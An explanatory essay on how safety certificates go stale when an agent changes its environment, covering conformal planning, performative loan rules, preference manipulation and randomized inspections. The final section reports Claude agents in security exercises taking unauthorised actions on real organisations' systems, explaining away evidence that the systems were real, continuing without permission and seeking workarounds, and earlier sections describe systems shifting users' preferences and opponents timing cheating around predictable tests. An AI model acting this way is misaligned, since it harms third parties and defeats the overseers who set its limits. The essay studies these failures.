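*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated car that predicts a pedestrian's path and keeps its distance. To set that distance, the car needs a radius around the predicted path that contains the pedestrian's real path at least 90 percent of the time. It can measure this radius on earlier runs. But a smaller radius lets the car drive closer, which makes the pedestrian react more strongly, so the radius may no longer be large enough.

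Their method therefore adds an allowance for the planned change in policy:

r_new ≥ q + β · (change in policy).

Here q is the radius measured under the current policy, and β caps how far the pedestrian's path can move for each unit of change in the car's controls. The size of the policy change depends in turn on the new radius. If κ caps how far the path can move per unit of change in the radius, and q is no larger than the old radius, the smallest safe choice is

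r_new = (q + κ · r_old) / (1 + κ).

In a second test, with quadcopters, the old radius was 8 metres and the measured radius was 1.31 metres. With κ = 0.6, this gave a next radius of 3.82 metres. The agent approaches the smaller radius in steps and takes new measurements after each step.

In the car test, a radius of about 0.54, measured once and never updated, eventually almost never contained the pedestrian's path. The corrected method settled at about 0.78 and met the 90 percent target. The simulated pedestrians move away from the car, so a path outside the radius didn't necessarily mean a collision. In the quadcopter test, every method avoided collisions, probably because the other aircraft had learned to avoid them too. The theorem that the radius settles requires κ below 1/3, so it doesn't cover the quadcopter test.

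### How a certified loan rule changes its applicants

Predictions that influence what they predict are called performative, and Perdomo and others began the study of them in machine learning in 2020. Suppose a bank has data showing that applicants with a score of at least 60 repay reliably enough, so it certifies 60 as the cut-off for automatic approval. Once the rule is public, every applicant raises their score by 6 points, a tenth of the cut-off, without becoming any more likely to repay. An applicant with a true score of 54 now shows 60 and gets the loan.

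The bank collects new data and finds that applicants now need a score of 66 to be safe. It raises the cut-off, and the applicants respond again.

| Round | Cut-off | Safe cut-off for the applicants it attracts | Lowest true score approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 66 | 54 |
| 2 | 66 | 66.6 | 59.4 |
| 3 | 66.6 | 66.66 | 59.94 |

The cut-off approaches 66.67, where the lowest true score approved is 60. At this stable point, the rule still suits the applicants after they respond to it. But every certificate before that was stale as soon as the bank used it, because it described the previous round's applicants.

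Retraining doesn't always settle down. If applicants could raise their scores by the whole cut-off, the bank would go from 60 to 120 to 180 and never catch up. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the general condition that Perdomo and others proved:

ε < γ / β.

In this formula, ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β how fast the slope of the loss can change. If the bank minimises a squared error, γ/β is 1, so the condition holds when ε is 0.1 but not when it is 1. According to the survey, retraining has no guarantee of converging if any of the theorem's assumptions fails.

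*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a 2026 result by Farina and Perdomo that assumes no limit on how the environment responds to the agent's models. If the agent uses any learning algorithm whose average regret approaches zero, a random mix of all the models it has deployed becomes approximately stable. However, the agent may have to deploy many models first, and stability doesn't limit the harm any one of them does.

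### Relaxing the rule from the safe side

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, offer a method that suits a pessimistic agent better. The bank starts with people reviewing every application and approves more of them automatically in each round. If a larger λ means a stricter rule, the bank may move from λ_old to λ only if

measured loss + confidence width + τ · (λ_old − λ) ≤ α.

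The loss is the share of applicants whom the system approves automatically and who then have serious repayment trouble, and α is the limit on that loss. The last term accounts for the applicants' response, so τ must be at least the maximum change in the loss per unit change in λ. Suppose α is 0.30, the measured loss under the new rule would be 0.10, the confidence width is 0.04 and τ is 1.4. That leaves 0.16, so the bank can lower λ by about 0.11 (0.16/1.4). It must see how the new applicants behave before lowering λ again.

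They tested this on real credit data with simulated responses, in which applicants close enough to the cut-off lowered their predicted risk of default by 0.3. With a large enough τ, the loss stayed within the limit, as the theorem guarantees. Some values of τ below the theoretical minimum also kept the final loss within the limit, so the guard can be stricter than necessary. Users still have to estimate τ from what they know about the applicants, which may be as hard as estimating a drift rate.

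The guard also disappears when the rule stays the same. It relies on applicants responding to each rule in one fixed way, so it gives no protection if they keep discovering new tricks. An agent that faces both kinds of change needs one allowance for time and another for changes to its own policy. In an earlier example, a certificate with a margin of 0.6 and a drift rate of 0.05 stayed valid for 11 steps. If adopting a new policy could reduce the margin by 0.3, the certificate would last only 5 steps.

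*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses data from a safe policy to calibrate how far a new policy may depart from the safe one. The agent knows how often each candidate policy would choose each action, so the method can account for the change in the agent's own behaviour. However, the guarantee still requires the mix of situations the agent meets to stay the same.

### When the system changes what people want

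Some agents measure safety by asking users whether a result is acceptable. If such an agent influences the users' preferences, it can re-test an action and renew a certificate that it should have withdrawn.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a system that can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob would at first rate this at −100, but exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as they come in gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps. They show that over any period longer than two steps, the best policy by this measure is always to show him the theories.

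A pessimistic agent that knew of the −100 would not take the first step, but it might get to the same place gradually. Suppose Bob accepts anything up to one point more extreme than his current taste, and each item he sees moves his taste by one point. After 20 items, each acceptable to him at the time, he accepts material he would have rejected at the start. SafeOpt extends its certified set in a similar way, from one action to the next, but its safety threshold doesn't move. Tests for harmful shifts would miss this if they used Bob's ratings, because the ratings never get worse.

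Holding the agent to Bob's original preferences prevents this, but if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the agent learns those preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then keeps encouraging those patterns even though he would later have questioned them.

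They compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. All eight either allow influence that people may not want or are so averse to risk that the system may do nothing in many situations. A pessimistic agent that required approval under every set of preferences Bob might come to have would probably be too averse to risk in the same way. No formula seems likely to settle which preferences should count, because changing the story without changing the numbers can make the same influence seem welcome.

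An agent's accurate predictions don't show that its influence on people is harmless. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however people respond to the predictions, but shows that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, a system that predicts a user will enjoy conspiracy theories may be right only because it has already changed that user's tastes.

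### Opponents who know when the test is

An attacker can exploit the test schedule. Suppose an agent relies on deliveries from a supplier and can inspect only one in ten. An inspection always reveals a bad delivery, but the agent doesn't notice bad deliveries it hasn't inspected. The supplier gains from every bad delivery but wants to avoid being caught. The three schedules below each use ten inspections per 100 deliveries, though the third does so only on average.

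| Inspection schedule | Supplier's strategy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every tenth delivery | Cheat on the other nine | 90 bad deliveries per 100, never caught |
| One at random in every ten | Wait for the inspection, then cheat until the next ten begin | 45 bad deliveries per 100 on average, never caught |
| Each delivery with a 10 percent chance | Cheat every time | Caught after 10 bad deliveries on average |

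The second schedule fails because the supplier can see when an inspection has taken place. If inspections were secret, that schedule would need at most ten deliveries to catch a supplier who always cheats. The third works even if the supplier sees every inspection, because the supplier can't use past inspections to predict the next one.

Random inspection times also make a clean record more informative. After 50 clean inspections on the fixed schedule, up to 90 percent of all deliveries could still have been bad. With random times, a supplier who had cheated on 6 percent of deliveries would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing all 50. But a clean record is evidence only about the past. A supplier who starts cheating afterwards still gets an average of nine bad deliveries through before one is caught, so random inspections are no use if a single bad delivery could be fatal.

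Random inspections can also deter cheating. With a 10 percent chance of inspection, a supplier loses money on average by cheating if being caught costs more than nine times what one undetected bad delivery earns. An attacker who can start again under a new name may lose little by being caught.

If tests happen at random so that an opponent can't predict them, a certificate may expire before the next test. If a certificate lasts 11 steps and each step has a 10 percent chance of a test, there is a 31 percent chance that no test happens in time. The agent can combine random tests with a compulsory one just before expiry. An opponent may then predict the compulsory test, but not the random ones before it.

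Testing at random times helps only if the opponent can't recognise a test. More generally, a defence that holds up against a fixed set of attacks can fail against attackers who adapt to the defence. If attackers can change conditions without limit, the impossibility result by Mannor and colleagues rules out keeping both regret and violation low in every case.

### Models that were told they had no internet access

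An agent can also rely on an assurance it never tested. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude language models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models worked as agents, choosing and carrying out long series of actions by themselves. Their instructions described a fictional scenario and said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

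| Model | What it stated | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was simulated | Explained away contrary evidence and continued |
| Internal research model | The internet was a replica, a conclusion it reached after testing | Stopped when it recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was real but part of the exercise | Continued without checking whether it had permission |
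| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The targets belonged to the exercise | Tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault prevented it, and it continued |

Anthropic's first report on three of the cases, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), had treated them as closer to operational failures, in which the models mistook real systems for simulated ones. The September assessment found that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident by itself, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised that the systems were real for only about 1 percent of its actions.

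Researchers also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. At one decision point, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5's output described the target as possibly real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the rate of unauthorised action stayed at about 45 percent. An unambiguous statement that the system was real prevented that action in every replay, though in 22 percent of them the model then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Replays start partway through a record of earlier misconduct, so these rates may not apply to a fresh task, but the comparisons between conditions are more reliable.

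The research model revised a false assumption, which shows that an agent can, but this may have been luck. In replays from the point where it had stopped, it did so within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. Opus 4.7's mistaken assumption was about permission. More evidence that the company was real made no clear difference to how often the model engaged with the company's system, but a notice forbidding access cut that rate from about 69 to 23 percent, and a direct instruction cut it to zero.

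These assurances resemble stale certificates in that the agents kept treating actions as permitted because of a condition that didn't hold, despite evidence against it. But a certificate goes stale when a true condition changes, whereas the statement about internet access was false from the start. It also had no error probability, margin or expiry date, because people supplied it rather than a learner deriving it from data. Unlike SafeOpt, which doesn't check for contradictory readings, Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence when it saw it out of context.

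Anthropic's confidence in the models was closer to a certificate, because it came from tests before release. Those tests had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, and they gave no warning of misconduct this severe. Anthropic also expects that models may learn to recognise tests and behave better in them. The incidents suggest that a model may also behave worse when it mistakes the real world for a test.

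Correct information about an agent's internet connection may not be enough to prevent unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

In later simulated exercises, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 percent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 percent of runs, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. That was true in these exercises, so the results don't show how the newer models would act if they said the same thing and were wrong.

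A pessimistic agent would allow that the assurance might be wrong and reject any action that would do serious harm if it were. It would also need a safe way to stop. In one set of replays, researchers told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. The model ended the task within four turns every time when the replay began at the point where its original target had disappeared. It ended the task within ten turns in only 40 percent of replays that began later, when it was already reasoning about whether the internet was real.
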